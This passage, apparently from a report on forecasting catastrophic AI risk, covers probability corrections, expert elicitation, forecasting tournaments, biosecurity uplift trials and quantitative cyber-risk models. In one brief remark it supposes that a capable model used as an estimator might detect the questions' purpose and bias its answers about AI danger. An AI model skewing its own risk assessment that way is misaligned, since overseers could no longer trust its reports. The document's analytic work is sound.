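P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

Suppose the report's published estimate of the risk is one in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that its argument has a serious flaw, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it does. The possibility of a flaw then adds a risk of one in a million, which makes the total about a thousand times higher than the published estimate.

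One in a thousand may even be too low an estimate of the chance that an argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues cite research suggesting that medical journals would retract between one and ten papers in every thousand if all of them received as much scrutiny as the best. The collider analysis put the danger from one exotic form of matter below two in a billion a year, but its argument had about 30 steps. With a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each step, the chance of at least one error is 0.3%. High stakes don't prevent such errors. In 1954 American weapons designers expected a bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had neglected a reaction involving one form of lithium, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

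Doubt about the argument behind a risk estimate of one in a billion almost always raises the estimate. Flawed arguments in general can overstate a danger as easily as understate it, but an estimate that low can hardly fall any further. Similarly, doubt about a very high estimate lowers it.

AI forecasts are rarely as low as one in a billion, so the correction is usually smaller. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert gave a 0.08% chance that AI would kill a tenth of humanity by 2030 if progress is slow. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the reasoning behind this estimate is badly wrong, and a 2% chance of the catastrophe if it is. The estimate then more than doubles, to about 0.18%. The same correction lowers the 5% forecast for 2050 under rapid progress only slightly, to 4.85%. An expert giving a personal judgement may already have allowed for being wrong, and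 applying the formula would then count that doubt twice. The formula is most useful for figures from a model or a company's safety analysis.

Using several arguments that don't share assumptions protects against a flaw in any one of them. If two independent arguments each have a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000. Two analyses that rely on the same laboratory test offer much less protection.

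### Are the probabilities too unreliable to use?

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, draw a more radical conclusion from the same problem. Forecasters can't use a model to estimate the chance that the model is wrong, so any allowance they make for that chance is a guess. Narayanan and Kapoor accept extinction forecasts as an academic exercise, but they object to governments using them to justify burdensome policies, such as restricting open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and alter. In their view, a government owes an explanation to the people a policy burdens, and there are only three ways to give one.

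Human extinction caused by AI has no reference class of past cases. People have suggested animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people, but none of these shows whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Forecasters also lack a theory like the one they have for asteroids, where astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can use physics to extrapolate to large ones. They are left with personal judgement, which varies widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it at almost zero.

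They also argue that a good track record cannot show whom to trust. They imagine one forecaster who knows every true probability and another who knows them too but never gives a forecast below 1%. If the questions cover events of every likelihood, it would take around a trillion forecasts to reveal reliably which forecaster is better using the Brier score, a common scoring method. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because most of those questions concern events that are not rare. If the second forecaster answered 1,000 unrelated questions about events with a true probability of 0.1%, the answers would imply that about ten of the events would happen. Only about one would, which would expose the exaggeration. It would still be hopeless to test a forecast of one in a million this way, or to find 1,000 questions that resemble human extinction caused by AI.

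Molly Hickman, who worked for the forecasting platform Metaculus, replied in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024) that people who refuse to give probabilities still make forecasts, but in vaguer words. When Narayanan and Kapoor discuss policies that would help even if the risk is "negligible", readers may take that to mean anything from one in a hundred to one in a billion. Her main example is Russia's invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022. The Metaculus forecast rose from 34% in December 2021 to 70% by 11 February, while published commentators still flatly contradicted one another. The example shows that forecasts without a clear reference class can be useful, but it isn't enough to support her case for forecasting AI risk, because forecasters of the invasion could watch troops gathering at a border and had their answer within weeks.

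A stronger reply is that governments have to choose, even if they choose to do nothing, so they have to work with rough and disputed probabilities. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the launch of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which engineers warned against even though they had no large trials to draw on. Narayanan and Kapoor make a judgement about probability themselves when they write that restricting AI development is likely to increase the risk of extinction. One reader commented under their essay that uncertainty applies to both sides of the argument.

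How reliable a forecast must be depends on the decision. A safeguard that costs $1 billion a year and halves the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe pays for itself if that chance is above 0.2% a year. A forecast of "between 0.5% and 5%" is therefore enough to justify the safeguard. A range from one in a million to 5% is not enough to decide either way, because it includes values on both sides of 0.2%. Estimates of extinction risk are much closer to this second case. Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore largely right about these estimates, although their conclusion gives no more support to leaving AI unrestricted than to restricting it.

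The objection is much weaker against narrower forecasts. Those who raise it accept forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects, because forecasters can build a track record on them. The $100 billion cyber event is harder to forecast than a milestone but easier than extinction. Its reference classes are imperfect, but switching between them changed the estimate about thirteenfold, not a hundredfold or more, and forecasters can check their assumptions against smaller attacks as they occur. Engineered disease and military escalation are harder because no past class of events fits the whole scenario, although base rates may fit some of the steps, as they do in models of bioterrorism. For loss of control to a system more capable than any that exists, there is almost no relevant historical record, so forecasters have to rely on judgement.

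## Asking experts and forecasters

An elicitation is a structured procedure for getting probability estimates from people, designed largely to keep one person's answer from swaying the others. Without one, an agency that wants an estimate usually calls a meeting, where the most senior person speaks first and everyone else drifts towards that person's answer.

### An elicitation from start to finish

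Suppose an agency wants a forecast for the question drafted earlier, about a single AI-driven event between 2027 and 2031 that kills at least 10,000 people or costs at least $100 billion. It first chooses a panel, whose members should preferably know different parts of the problem, because specialists in one field are likely to overlook the same things. The invented panel in this example has five members, though real panels usually have more.

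Each member studies the question alone and writes down the lowest plausible probability, then the highest, then a best estimate. The best estimate comes last because people who start with it tend to stay too close to it when they consider the extremes, an effect psychologists call anchoring.

A facilitator then circulates the answers and reasons. The panel discusses them and learns that the AI researcher had counted five years of AI-assisted scams as one event, which the question excludes. The insurer had looked only at past claims and didn't know that hundreds of electricity companies run the same control software. Everyone then answers again in private.

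| Panelist | First answer (lowest, highest) | Revised answer |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer | 1% (0.5%, 3%) | 2% |
| Superforecaster | 2% (0.5%, 6%) | 3% |
| Security engineer | 4% (1%, 10%) | 4% |
| Grid operator | 10% (2%, 25%) | 8% |
| AI researcher | 40% (10%, 70%) | 15% |

These steps follow the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"). The older Delphi method, which the survey of 272 AI risk specialists followed, keeps panelists apart and anonymous, so they exchange reasons only in writing. Anonymity keeps junior panelists from deferring to famous ones, but a misreading of a question can go unnoticed through several rounds of written comments when a short conversation would have revealed it. Under the IDEA protocol, panelists talk freely and don't have to agree, since their second answers are also private.

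The agency now has to turn five answers into one. The median is 4% in both rounds. The mean falls from 11.4% to 6.4%, almost entirely because the AI researcher reread the question. A third option is the geometric mean of the odds. Odds are the probability of an event divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a 20% chance is odds of 0.25. For *n* panelists,

pooled odds = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

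The revised answers correspond to odds of 0.0204, 0.0309, 0.0417, 0.0870 and 0.1765. Their geometric mean is 0.0526, a probability of 5.0%. This method uses everyone's answer and compares odds as ratios, so a move from 1% to 2% counts about as much as one from 10% to 18%. However, one very low answer can sharply reduce the result. If the insurer had written 0.001% instead of 2%, the pooled figure would have dropped to 1.1%, and an answer of zero would have made it zero. The median would have stayed at 4% in both cases, so it is safer for a large panel in which some people answer carelessly. Either figure should come with the range of answers, here 2% to 15%.

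Some forecasting platforms also "extremise" the result, pushing it further from 50%. Metaculus does this to correct for systematic biases in how people judge. The usual argument is that if several people lean the same way for different reasons, their combined evidence is stronger than any one person's. Raising the panel's odds to the power 1.5 would cut its forecast from 5% to 1.2%. That is a big change to make to a catastrophe forecast, where the panelists have mostly read the same few reports and nobody can check whether the correction helps.

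Scoring has to wait until the question resolves. The Brier score is (p − o)², where p is the forecast and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. Someone who believes the probability is q but reports p can expect a score of

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

which is lowest when p equals q. A rule with this property is "proper", because forecasters do best by reporting what they believe. Scoring by the plain distance between p and o would not be proper. Someone who believes 4% would then expect a penalty of about 0.077 for saying so and only 0.04 for saying zero.

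If the five years pass without a catastrophe, the insurer scores 0.0004 and the AI researcher 0.0225. Both scores are excellent, since answering 50% to everything scores 0.25, and the difference between them is little evidence of who understood the risk better. Comparing forecasters' skill takes many questions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, superforecasters scored 0.081 over a large set of questions, against 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best language model in that comparison.

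### The tournament of 2022

From June to October 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT, 169 people joined the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were superforecasters, and others specialized in AI, nuclear weapons, disease or existential risk in general. They forecast alone, then in teams, and could win money for both accuracy and persuading others. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert put the chance of a global catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 20% and of human extinction at 6%, while the median superforecaster said 9% and 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that it would cause extinction by 2100, about eight times the median superforecaster's 0.38%.

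Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views. They think people looked for evidence that confirmed their views as the risk of an embarrassing result moved further into the future. People who were strongly concerned about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

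Practical problems may explain some of the failure. In a comment under the announcement, one participant recalled waiting more than a week for feedback on a forecast and having forgotten the reasoning by the time it came. Another wanted calls instead of comment threads. The two sides may therefore have disagreed less stubbornly than the result suggests. But people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for nuclear weapons and disease, so their answers seem to reflect a general outlook more than separate judgements about each risk.

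The makeup of the panel probably affected the results as well. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and members of that movement often regard AI as one of the greatest dangers to humanity. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Those who stayed were willing to spend months debating catastrophic risks with strangers, and their views probably differed from those of experts who declined to take part.

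Anchoring is hard to rule out. The tournament's briefing on AI listed seven earlier estimates of the risk, four of them exactly 5%. Members of the public were clearly following cues of this kind, since their median answer fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million when the format changed. An employee of the institute replied to one commenter that experts already had considered views and superforecasters are more fluent with probabilities, so both should be less affected. That is plausible, but the effect on the public was more than five orders of magnitude, and even a small fraction of it would matter to a dispute between 3% and 0.38%. The easiest precaution is to ask half of the panel for percentages and half for odds, and to keep earlier estimates out of the briefing until everyone has answered once.

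### What the 2025 check found

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with the outcomes. Superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public.

Neither group foresaw how fast AI would improve on tests. The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened:

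| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts were wrong too, but less so, with an average of 24.6% against 9.7%. Across the full set of 38 questions, however, short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with estimates of long-run risk, so the experts' smaller error is not a reason to put more trust in their higher estimates of AI risk.

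Both superforecasters and experts overestimated progress in some other technologies. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed about 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Forecasters therefore erred in both directions, underestimating how well software would do on exams and overestimating progress that depended on financing and building factories.

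Taking the median of the panel's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over the typical individual, a large gain for no extra work. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Even the median did not beat the trend formula. This is partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't occur, and it is hard to beat a forecast of no change or a continued trend on such questions.

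### A test score and an epidemic

*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute's next large study, directly linked AI test results to the risk of a catastrophe. In 2025, the institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert said 0.3%. The institute then asked for the same probability under thirteen hypothetical advances in AI. The median expert's estimate rose to 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers how to fix experiments that have gone wrong.

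Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, ran the test and found that OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025.

Taken literally, the experts' answers then put the risk at 1.5%. This is consistent with their overall estimate of 0.3%. If the risk is 1.5% when AI passes the test, an overall risk of 0.3% implies at most a one-in-five chance of passing, and people who expected AI to pass after 2030 would have put the chance lower than that. So the experts were apparently reasoning coherently from a wrong belief about how good AI was.

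But they might not have settled on 1.5%. In a survey that began after o3 had passed the test, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists how likely a human-caused outbreak was in 2028 (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). An outbreak could also qualify by causing $1 trillion in damage, which should have raised the probability slightly, but the median answer was again 0.3%. The comparison is loose because this was a different panel, but a hypothetical test result may sound more alarming than the same result does once it has happened and life has gone on as before. Forecasters who use conditional estimates should ask the panel again when the condition is met.

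The median expert in the 2025 study put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus, but at 0.4% if two further conditions held. First, AI companies would have to keep their leading models' parameters private and protect the models against jailbreaking (tricks that get a model to ignore its safety rules). Second, major economies would have to require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. Together, these safeguards would remove about nine-tenths of the increase in risk. This is encouraging, but the estimate assumes that the safeguards work as intended everywhere, and a single capable open-weight model would break the first condition.

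### The trial with 153 novices

The experts had assumed that an AI able to answer virologists' questions would help an untrained person a good deal. The research nonprofit Active Site tested this in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory and received goals but no instructions. The main measure was whether they completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus.

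Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded, or 5.2%, and five of the 76 without it, or 6.6%. Parry and colleagues had collected forecasts before anyone knew the result:

| | Internet only | With AI as well | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The forecast for the AI group was badly wrong. If the true success rate had been 27%, the chance of four or fewer successes would have been about one in a million. The predicted gain of 15 percentage points also seems far too high, since a rough 95% interval for the real difference runs from nine points worse to six points better.

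It is much less clear that forecasters were wrong about the ratio. With so few successes in either group, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Hong and colleagues afterwards pooled the data from all five tasks in a statistical model, and estimated that AI multiplied success on the core sequence by 1.32, with a plausible range from 0.69 to 2.35. The forecasters' ratio of 2.3 falls just inside that range. The virologists had the worst forecasts of both success rates, but those forecasts implied a ratio of 1.3, almost the same as the estimate. Their mistake seems to have been forgetting how hard laboratory work is for a beginner, not overrating AI.

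AI did help with parts of the work. In Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, 69% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the group without AI, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The AI group did slightly worse at assembling DNA, with 16% succeeding against 18%. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model. Over the eight weeks, the people using AI came to think it was less helpful, while those without it, who like the forecasters were judging its help without having used it for the work, grew more convinced that it would have helped them.

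The novices' lack of manual skill may be only part of the explanation. In a later analysis, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), of SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, went through the conversations and laboratory notebooks for the DNA task. They found that the AI models had often given wrong advice at a stage that involves only analysing sequences on a computer. Of the 60 people with AI who ordered materials, only 29 ended up using a combination that could have worked. Twelve of those 29 (41%) succeeded at the hands-on stage, a respectable rate for beginners. The 2026 models they tested no longer made those mistakes. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue more generally that biosecurity professionals should not count on inexperience to stop an attacker.

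The trial is therefore good evidence about the AI of mid-2025 and much weaker evidence about later systems. One of its designers, in an account published by METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, notes that four leading models came out while the trial was running. The trial cost $1.9 million, and the designer proposes running such trials about twice a year. Active Site intends to repeat its trial. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters how the AI group would do in a repeat with newer models, and the median forecast was a success rate of 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030. Half of the forecasters chose a figure between 6% and 7.5% for 2026, a spread of about one participant in a group of 77. They had just seen the AI group's 5.2% success rate in the first trial and one another's answers, so their close agreement may partly reflect anchoring on that rate.

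Learning the result only slightly changed the forecasts of an actual outbreak. Of the 65 people who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The forecasters said they would raise their estimate to 0.7% if a future trial found 25% success with AI and 5% without. They therefore expect a fivefold gain in skill to roughly double the risk, presumably because an attacker needs more than laboratory skill.

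### How far the pattern holds

Forecasters underestimated AI's performance on tests and overestimated it in the laboratory. The evidence that they underestimated test performance is fairly good. They did so in all four of the tournament's AI results and on the virology test, and the experts' low forecast for software tasks in 2026 points the same way. But this evidence all reflects the same burst of progress, so it is not independent, and forecasters could start to overestimate test performance if progress slows.

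The evidence for the second half comes from a single trial, and the forecasters also overestimated how well the group without AI would do. Hong and colleagues mention that forecasters tend to overestimate treatment effects in social science experiments too, so the error may have little to do with AI. The climate forecasts at least suggest that physical work often goes more slowly than people expect.

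The Active Site trial's result may not carry over to work done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), 57 novices attempted computer-based biology problems, some written and some requiring programming. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. A cyberattack is more like this kind of work than like laboratory work, so someone who discounts AI's practical effect on hacking because of the Active Site trial could be making a serious mistake.

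The trial also shows why it is risky to rely on one group of forecasters. Superforecasters came closest on the laboratory results, though with groups this small the differences between them and the experts were not statistically significant. They had been furthest off on the AI tests. People who generally predict less change than others do would be expected to get both results, because they look skilled only when AI disappoints.

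A good forecasting record can be misleading when the events are rare. Suppose a forecaster faces ten unrelated questions about disasters, each with a true probability of 2%. There is an 82% chance that none of them happens, and then someone who answered 0% to all ten gets a better Brier score than someone who gave the correct 2%. Over short periods, people who dismiss rare dangers will therefore usually score better, until one occurs. The next large group of tournament questions resolves in 2030, but the results will settle little about extinction by 2100. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists, to which superforecasters gave 1% and experts 9%.

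In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) proposed scoring people on how well they predict other forecasters' answers when the questions themselves can't be scored in time. The 2022 tournament used this method, and the participants who predicted others' answers best gave lower estimates for every kind of catastrophe. The method rewards people who understand the opposing side and penalises those who wrongly assume that everybody shares their fears, but it only measures knowledge of opinion. A forecaster in early 2022 who perfectly predicted the others' answers about the Mathematical Olympiad would have scored very well and still been wrong about the Olympiad.

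## Modelling one pathway step by step

To model how AI could cause a catastrophe, an analyst describes one route from a cause to a harm, breaks it into steps and estimates each step separately. The analyst therefore has to explain how the catastrophe would happen, which a panel can skip when it puts the overall chance at, say, 4%. Separate estimates also let people who disagree about the total see which step they disagree about. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, argue that the causal story and the estimates belong together. Analysts who start without a story tend to estimate whatever is easiest to measure, but a story alone gives them little help in deciding which danger to tackle first.

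The approach comes from the nuclear and aerospace industries. Jackson and colleagues single out the American Reactor Safety Study of 1975, the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the chance of a catastrophic failure in a complex system.

### Trees, networks and simulations

A fault tree starts from the unwanted event and works backwards to its causes. In an invented example, a city loses power if the grid's control software fails and the manual backup fails too. In any one year, there is a 4% chance that a faulty update brings the software down and a 6% chance that an intruder does. Either is enough, so the analyst joins them with an OR gate:

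P(software fails) = 1 − (1 − 0.04) × (1 − 0.06) = 9.8%

The blackout happens only if both the software and the backup fail, so the analyst joins the two failures with an AND gate, which multiplies their probabilities. If the backup fails one time in ten, the chance of a blackout is 9.8% × 10%, or just under 1% a year.

An event tree runs forwards from a first event to its possible consequences. Suppose the control software fails. Nine times out of ten, the backup works and the power stays on. If the backup fails too, engineers have a 70% chance of restoring power within a day. The control software has a 9.8% chance of failing each year, so the yearly chance of a blackout lasting longer than a day is 9.8% × 10% × 30%, or about 0.3%.

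Both kinds of tree are awkward to use when one fact affects several steps. Suppose one intruder in five is highly skilled, with a 50% chance of breaking into the software and a 50% chance of disabling the backup. The other intruders have a 5% chance of each. Averaged over all intruders, each step has a 14% chance of success, and multiplying the two gives 2%. The correct chance that an intruder manages both is 5.2%, because an intruder who manages one step is more likely to manage the other. A Bayesian network accounts for this by including skill as a separate item, with arrows to both steps and a probability of success for each level of skill. It can also be used to update estimates. Once an intruder has broken into the software, the chance that they are highly skilled rises from 20% to 71%, and the chance that they will also disable the backup rises from 14% to 37%.

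These calculations need exact inputs, which forecasters rarely have. Monte Carlo simulation lets them enter ranges instead. A computer draws a random value for each input, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times. Suppose a country faces either 10 or 100 serious attacks a year, and either 1% or 10% of them succeed, with both values of each input equally likely. About a quarter of the runs then give 0.1 successful attacks a year, half give one, and a quarter give ten. The median is one, but the mean is about three because the runs that give ten raise the average much more than those that give 0.1 lower it.

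### From a benchmark score to a yearly loss

In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), Murray, Barrett and colleagues at SaferAI combine these tools into a six-step method. SaferAI is a nonprofit that studies how to manage AI risks.

The analyst first chooses which scenarios to model. For cyberattacks, the researchers sort possible attacks by attacker, target and type, which gives 560 combinations. They keep a small set, favouring attacks that are realistic, have been common, and seem likely to change with AI.

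In the second step, the analyst turns each scenario into a formula:

yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

If 100 criminal groups each make ten attempts a year, succeed 5% of the time and do $1 million of damage per success, the loss is $50 million a year. AI could affect any of these four factors, and the effects multiply, so raising each factor by half would make the loss about five times as large. Modellers usually need to split the chance of success further, because an attack has several stages. Murray and colleagues stop splitting when an expert could reasonably estimate each part. Experts have to weigh many things at once to answer a broad question, but very narrow questions limit the model to particular methods of attack and miss others.

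The third step is to estimate every factor for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help. The analyst relies mostly on historical data, and an outside specialist checks the figures. To test whether this check catches mistakes, the researchers falsified three of twelve probabilities, and the reasons given for those three, before sending the set to one specialist. The specialist objected to all three. The test was small, but few groups have tried anything like it.

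Next, the analyst picks measurable signs of what AI can do. In practice these are benchmarks, standard sets of tasks that are easy to run on any model. In the fifth step, experts connect the benchmark to the attack. They take one benchmark task at a time and suppose it is the hardest that an AI can reliably solve, meaning more than nine times out of ten. They then estimate, for example, how likely a criminal group with full access to that AI is to develop the malware it needs. Repeating this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty gives a curve that relates benchmark performance to probability. When a new AI model comes out, the analyst can use its score to read the probability off the curve without consulting the experts again.

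The last step is a Monte Carlo simulation. For quantities such as damage, the researchers fit a curve with a lowest value *a*, a most likely value *m* and a highest value *b*. Its mean is

(a + 4m + b) / 6

so damage of $1 million to $21 million, most likely $2 million, averages $5 million. Each run of the simulation takes all its values from one randomly chosen expert. Someone who expects AI to help a lot with one step often expects the same of the others, and mixing experts within a run would partly average that disagreement away.

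### Nine kinds of cyberattack

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. For one of them, ransomware attacks on small businesses, the team approached 43 cybersecurity specialists and recruited nine, who followed the IDEA protocol. The model had ten factors with five benchmark tasks each, so a complete set was 50 estimates per specialist, each with a range and reasons.

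That was too much work to repeat eight times, so for the other scenarios the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five invented specialists with different backgrounds. A human specialist checked its answers for implausible values.

The researchers used two benchmarks. Cybench consists of 40 competition-style hacking puzzles, and BountyBench consists of 40 real software flaws that the AI has to find, exploit or repair. They compared three levels of AI: one too weak to solve even the easiest task, the best available in 2025, and one that can solve every task. For the 2025 level, they used scores of 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench.

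In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated yearly loss was higher with the AI of 2025 than without AI. It rose further with an AI that solves every task, which is probably the better guide to late 2026. With the AI of 2025, the estimated loss from phishing by amateurs increased the most. None of the four factors explained the increases across all scenarios, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the main factor. In the ransomware models, the number of attackers rose for small companies but hardly at all for large ones, so there was no clear sign that AI lets criminals move on to bigger victims.

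AI raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios, but this doesn't mean that it makes seven in nine kinds of cyberattack worse. The researchers left out scenarios in which they expected AI to make a negligible difference, and people estimated AI's effect in only one of the nine. The estimated fall in risk for the two exceptions, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, is also doubtful. The language model's explanation was that the tools of 2025 could hinder an expert attacker, but its ranges also tended to be narrower and more symmetrical than those in the no-AI estimates. In the damage example above, lowering the top of the range from $21 million to $9 million cuts the mean from $5 million to $3 million without changing the most likely value. Part of the apparent fall in risk may therefore come from how the language model expresses uncertainty.

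Both experts and the language model estimated the small-business scenario. The language model's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. In some cases, the experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was more than ten times as large as the language model's. Moderate differences can produce a gap that size because the factors are multiplied. If three factors are each 55% lower, the total is 11 times lower. The language model was also less consistent, and its estimates of harm were sometimes lower for an AI that could solve a harder task. The experts made odd mistakes too. One gave a figure three times lower than the no-AI value, apparently without noticing that value.

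Murray and colleagues think the language model may be underestimating the total risk, but nobody knows which set of estimates is closer to the truth. Jackson and colleagues also worry about circularity, because the estimator is the same kind of system as the one being assessed. A more capable model that detects the purpose of the questions could bias its answers about the danger of AI.

The researchers advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers. They consider the comparisons more useful, for example when deciding which defences to improve first.

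### A lone attacker and an epidemic

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, uses a simpler model for a much graver event. The event is an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths that begins with an attack by one person or a group of up to five. The model has six factors:

- A is the number of people with a given level of education and enough money.
- L is the share of them who could make a virus in a laboratory.
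- O is the share of those who would also succeed in the real world, outside ideal laboratory conditions.
- R is the share who would try in a given year.
- E is the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic.
- D is the number of deaths if it does.

Multiplying the first five gives the yearly chance of an epidemic. Righetti estimates A, L, O and R separately for three groups of people, first without AI's help and then with it. The hypothetical AI raises by ten percentage points the share of science and engineering graduates who could make a virus, and it helps attackers plan. Where the table shows two values, the second is with AI. The last row is the product of the four above it.

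| | Biology PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| L | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| O | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| R, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Capable attackers per year | 0.0060 → 0.0121 | 0.0020 → 0.0436 | 0.0007 → 0.0132 |

The last row adds up to 0.0087 without AI and 0.069 with it. E is 20% in both cases, so the chance of an epidemic is about 0.17% a year without AI and 1.4% with it. Righetti's simulation, which uses ranges instead of single values, gives 0.15% and 1.05%. (The summary table in the report labels O as the share who would be "caught or stopped", the opposite of the definition in the body. Read that way, the figures would give 2.4% with AI, much further from the simulated result.)

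Without AI, biology PhDs account for about 70% of the risk, although graduates outnumber them by more than a hundred to one. With AI, graduates account for 63%, so a safeguard aimed at biology PhDs would miss most of the risk.

The estimates are very uncertain, with a 90% range of 0.02% to 1.4% without AI and 0.15% to 12.75% with it. The top of each range is at least 70 times the bottom. The central figures appear to be medians, but a calculation of expected harm needs the mean. If the uncertainty is roughly symmetrical on a log scale, the mean is about 0.35% without AI and 2.6% with it, which is more than twice the headline figure.

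L is one of the least certain factors. An earlier assessment by 12 experts gave highly skilled people a 55–75% chance of success, while an estimate based on survey answers was about 11% for biology PhDs. Righetti settled on 20%. The AI in the second calculation is also hypothetical, and the Active Site trial found no clear benefit to novices from mid-2025 models. Six specialists and five superforecasters who reviewed the analysis gave median estimates of 0.1% and 0.6%. These are close to the original figures, but the reviewers had seen those figures, so anchoring may explain some of the agreement.

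### How multiplying steps goes wrong

Suppose a catastrophe needs five steps, each with a 50% chance of happening. If the steps are independent, the chance that all five happen is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If one hidden cause decides every step, so that either all of them happen or none do, the chance is 50%. The probabilities of the individual steps are the same in both cases, so they cannot be used to tell which total is right.

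AI makes this problem worse because the same system may help with every step. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. Touzet and colleagues find that published estimates of AI risk tend to overlook these dependencies.

When steps tend to succeed together, assuming independence understates the risk from a long chain of steps but overstates the risk from a long list of alternative routes. For example, if an attacker has five alternative routes, each with a 50% chance of success, independence implies a 97% chance that at least one works. If the routes all succeed or all fail together, the chance is only 50%.

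Wrongly assuming that failures are independent is most dangerous when someone uses that assumption to argue that a system is safe. Five safeguards that each fail one time in ten would all fail together once in 100,000 times if they were independent. If all five rely on the same AI model and one trick fools it, they could all fail together one time in ten.

Small errors also compound over a long chain. If each of ten steps has a 90% probability, the whole chain has a probability of 35%, but at 80% per step it falls to 11%. A cautious expert who lowers every estimate by ten percentage points can therefore cut the total by more than two thirds, even though no single estimate looks unreasonable.

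The standard remedy for dependence is to estimate each step on the assumption that all the earlier ones have succeeded. Multiplying such estimates is always correct:

P(all steps) = P(s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁) × P(s₃ | s₁, s₂) × …

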